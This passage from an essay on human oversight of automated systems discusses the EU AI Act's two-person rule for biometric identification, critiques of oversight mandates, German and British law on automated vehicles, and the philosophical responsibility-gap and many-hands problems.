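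Neither article specifies how much time the overseer must have. A stop button is no use for an action that takes two seconds, and some systems, such as an aircraft's flight controls, have no safe state to stop in. But Article 14 lets the form of oversight vary with the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, and the Act's preamble mentions built-in limits that the system cannot override. The provider of a very fast system would have to rely mostly on such limits, which people set beforehand.

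Many of the fast systems in earlier sections are outside these two articles. The Act excludes military systems and leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own safety laws. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the amendments moved machinery into the same group as cars and aircraft.

### Two people for one face

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies a person at a distance, for example by comparing a face on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

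The two-person rule has a wide exception. It does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Governments can therefore drop the second person in settings where a wrong match may lead to an arrest or a deportation. A stadium or a shop would still have to follow the rule, if data protection law lets it use such a system at all.

Article 26 sets a different check for police who search recorded images for a suspect. They need authorisation from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They may get it up to 48 hours after using the system, and they don't need it for the first identification of a possible suspect based on verifiable facts linked to the offence. A judge is more independent than a colleague in the same office, but the judge authorises the use of the system and does not check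 whether the match is right. The article separately bars police from relying on such a match alone to make a decision that harms someone legally.

None of these rules are in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start date for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company that buys a system before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design may therefore never have to assign a second person to oversee it.

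### What "separately" requires

The Act doesn't define "separately". The preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces, allows the two people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. It also says that the checks should not cause unnecessary delay and that entries in the system's log could be enough to record them. On the loosest reading, a deployer would comply even if the second person clicked "confirm" after seeing the operator do so.

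Suppose each reviewer, working alone, would accept 20 percent of false matches. This figure is invented, and the results use Swain and Guttmann's equations for dependence.

| How the second reviewer works | Dependence | False matches that both accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches a verdict with no influence from the first | Zero | 4% |
| Tends to follow the first | High | 12% |
| Always follows the first | Complete | 20% |

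The log would show two confirmations for every accepted match in all three rows, so an inspector could not tell the rows apart. The better reading of "separately" is that each reviewer compares the images and records a verdict before seeing the other's, because otherwise the word adds almost nothing to "at least two".

Even then the two checks would not be fully independent, since hiding the first verdict may not stop the second reviewer from loafing. Face-matching software searches a large database for the most similar face, so a wrong match tends to look like the right person to both reviewers. Someone who knew that the man in the database was abroad that day would be more useful than a second reviewer looking at the same blurred picture.

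A deployer could at least measure how well its pairs of reviewers do by planting known false matches among the real ones. If a pair rejected about 300 planted matches without accepting any, the deployer could be 95 percent confident that the pair accepts fewer than 1 percent of false matches. At half a minute each, checking 300 planted matches would take two and a half hours.

### Two confirmations in a few seconds

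Suppose a stadium camera identifies a banned fan 20 seconds before he reaches the turnstile, and two reviewers each need 12 seconds to compare the images. They finish in time if they start together, but if the second waits for the first, they need 24 seconds and the fan is already inside. Working at the same time also makes it harder for one reviewer to copy the other, but it requires two trained people to be free at that moment.

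If reviewers have only five seconds, no review arrangement works, and the stadium is not allowed to act on the biometric match. The delay is acceptable at a turnstile, because the reviewers can finish their work and stewards can look for the person in the stands. It would be unacceptable for an anti-collision system or a reactor shutdown, where waiting is the dangerous choice. Article 14(5) is supervision by consent, in which two people must approve before any action, so it suits only decisions for which doing nothing is reasonably safe.

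### Can people do what these laws require?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that laws like these assume, without anyone having checked, that people can do the oversight required of them. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect. The second is that the policies make a faulty algorithm look safe, and when it does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the problem. His examples include police officers who trusted face-recognition matches too much. Workload also makes oversight harder. In a remark to the Financial Times, quoted in the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025), Green pointed out that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule.

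Walter (2023) similarly complained that the draft AI Act gave no consideration to human error in supervision. He cited an online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's wrong recommendations. This complaint was a little unfair, because the draft mentioned automation bias, but it only required that overseers be able to remain aware of it, as the final Act does. In Skitka's crew experiment, training about such errors did not reduce omissions.

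One reply to Green is that poor oversight may still be better than none. Evidence that people miss many of an algorithm's errors doesn't show that removing those people would improve the results. The AI Act also has other requirements, such as those on accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 particularly targets the risks that remain after those requirements are applied. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that specialists don't regard oversight as a catch-all.

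Green's criticism is much stronger where a human reviewer is the main safeguard. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that American policymakers are quickly making human review the default safeguard for AI in government, in the White House's policy framework and in state bills.

Green would put the burden on the agency, which would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency adopted the algorithm. Walter likewise wanted human monitors only where someone had shown that they prevent harm in that particular use. Both proposals would take longer than appointing an overseer, but the extra time would be spent before an emergency rather than during one.

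Companies don't yet meet this requirement. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes firms that assume an organisation chart satisfies Article 26. A chart shows who has the job, but not whether that person has had any training or may overrule the system.

Regulators will have to decide what evidence of compliance to accept. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works in practice. Only a test can establish that someone presses a stop button in time, though a checklist is enough to confirm that the button exists.

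Official guidance has so far concentrated on other parts of the Act. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 covered the practices the Act bans. In July 2026 it published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and on transparency, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The amended Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, which would be the natural place to explain what "separately" means, but sets no deadline.

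### Three legal designs for automated vehicles

Lawmakers regulating automated vehicles have had to decide who is responsible when no person could have acted in time. Germany has two approaches, and Britain has added a third.

| Design | What the individual must do | What companies take on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible person inside (Germany, 2017) | Stay alert enough to take over without delay | Build a car that asks for help with enough time to spare |
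| Technical supervisor (Germany, 2021) | Respond to the car's signals, approve or refuse manoeuvres, switch the system off | Build a car that reaches a safe stop by itself, maintain it, and make sure someone does the supervising |
| Licensed operator (Britain, 2024) | Whatever job the company assigns | Detect and deal with problems during the journey |

Under the German law of 2017, the person who switches on automated driving is still the driver. They may look away from the road, but they must take over when the car signals them to or when conditions obviously no longer suit the system. The second duty is awkward because a driver who is allowed to look away may not notice those conditions. The law requires the car to leave the driver enough time to take over, but doesn't specify how many seconds.

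The 2021 law allows driverless cars in approved areas. Each needs a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person but can sit in a control centre and doesn't have to watch the car continuously. If the car can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it stops somewhere safe and may propose a manoeuvre, which the supervisor approves or refuses. The supervisor's job starts when the car signals, so it doesn't include preventing a crash that develops in two seconds. The car's registered keeper, usually a company, pays for damage even if nobody was at fault, and must carry insurance that also covers the supervisor.

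Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves more responsibility to companies. Each authorised car has a company, its "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for how it drives. If the car must have someone on board who can take over, that person is the "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. This protection ends if the car signals the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. It applies only to authorised cars, so a safety driver in a prototype, like the one convicted after the Tempe crash, would not be protected.

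For journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed organisation must oversee the car. No individual has the legal role that Germany gives its supervisor. The company decides how many people to put in the control room, and the government can fine it or take away its licence if it oversees the cars badly. This suits shift work, where the person who answers a car's request may never have seen that car before. But an employee may find it harder to refuse an unsafe manoeuvre when the law gives the authority to the company. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so nobody can yet compare the results.

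### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that any of these people or companies can fairly take the blame for a machine that learns. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its name. It has four steps:

1. We can justly blame people for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes its own behaviour, so its maker can't predict everything it will do.
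3. Its operator can't make up for this if the machine has better information or works too fast for a person to supervise.
4. Some of the harm it does is therefore harm for which we can't justly blame anyone.

One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts that learns traffic patterns by trial and error and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The maker can't remove such errors because they are part of how the lifts learn. Matthias also considers putting a human expert behind each machine, but argues that a system for diagnosing cancer in a remote clinic exists precisely because the clinic has no expert. He thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so society has to deal with the responsibility gap.

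The weak point is the move from the first three steps to the fourth. A company that can't predict a particular error can still know that errors will happen, and it chooses where to use the machine and within what limits. We can blame it for a reckless choice without claiming it controlled the final action. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a lift maker might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings. But if the company took every reasonable precaution, his conclusion stands, and there may be nobody to blame.

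Victims can still get compensation. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. In Germany, the keeper is liable even without fault. In Britain, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) discusses both moral responsibility and liability, given how little anyone can predict about a learning robot.

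Insurance payouts close only part of the gap. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates blame from three other things that may go missing, which a payout does not address: people's ability to explain themselves to those they affect, officials' duty to answer to the public, and a sense of being responsible for preventing harm.

The argument also explains less about past accidents than one might expect. Power Peg, Patriot's criteria for a hostile missile and the one-second braking delay in Uber's car were all fixed choices that people had made and could have inspected. The difficulty in those cases was that many people each had a little control.

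### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are answerable for an outcome only if they helped to cause it, knowing what they were doing and free to do otherwise.
2. In a large organisation, many people each contribute a small part, and few of them know what the others are doing.
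3. So nobody meets the conditions for the outcome as a whole.
4. So nobody is answerable for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that the more complex a technological system is, the harder it is to say who was responsible for what it did.

Thompson did not accept the fourth step. He also rejected the easy alternatives of blaming whoever is at the top, which ignores how much subordinates decide for themselves, and blaming the whole group, which treats the person who objected like the person who pressed ahead. He wanted to judge each official by what that official did, knew and could have done. People can then answer for their own part even if nobody answers for the whole, and blame doesn't have to be divided among them. The Swiss court that convicted Skyguide's managers reasoned in much the same way.

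This takes a long investigation, which is one reason organisations prefer to name somebody beforehand. Naming one person helps in practice because colleagues know whom to call, that person has to explain what happened, and no task is left to whoever feels like doing it. But it doesn't address the second step of the argument, because the other people still contributed.

Suppose the hospital with the two-person rule for isolating a server names the night analyst as accountable, and the intruder spreads while the analyst is trying to wake the server's owner. The analyst can explain the delay but could not have changed the rule. Naming the analyst obscures the responsibility of the people who wrote the rule, and makes the analyst what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Naming the hospital's head of security is more meaningful because that person can change the rule and the rota, but they were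 asleep at 3 a.m. and can answer only for the preparations.

Naming someone solves the problem if their powers match what they must answer for, and otherwise hides it. In a modest example, Britain's Act provides for companies to nominate an individual to be responsible for the safety information they give the government. Prosecutors can charge that person as well as the company if the information is false or missing. The nominee answers only for this information, which one person with the right access can check, and not for every crash.
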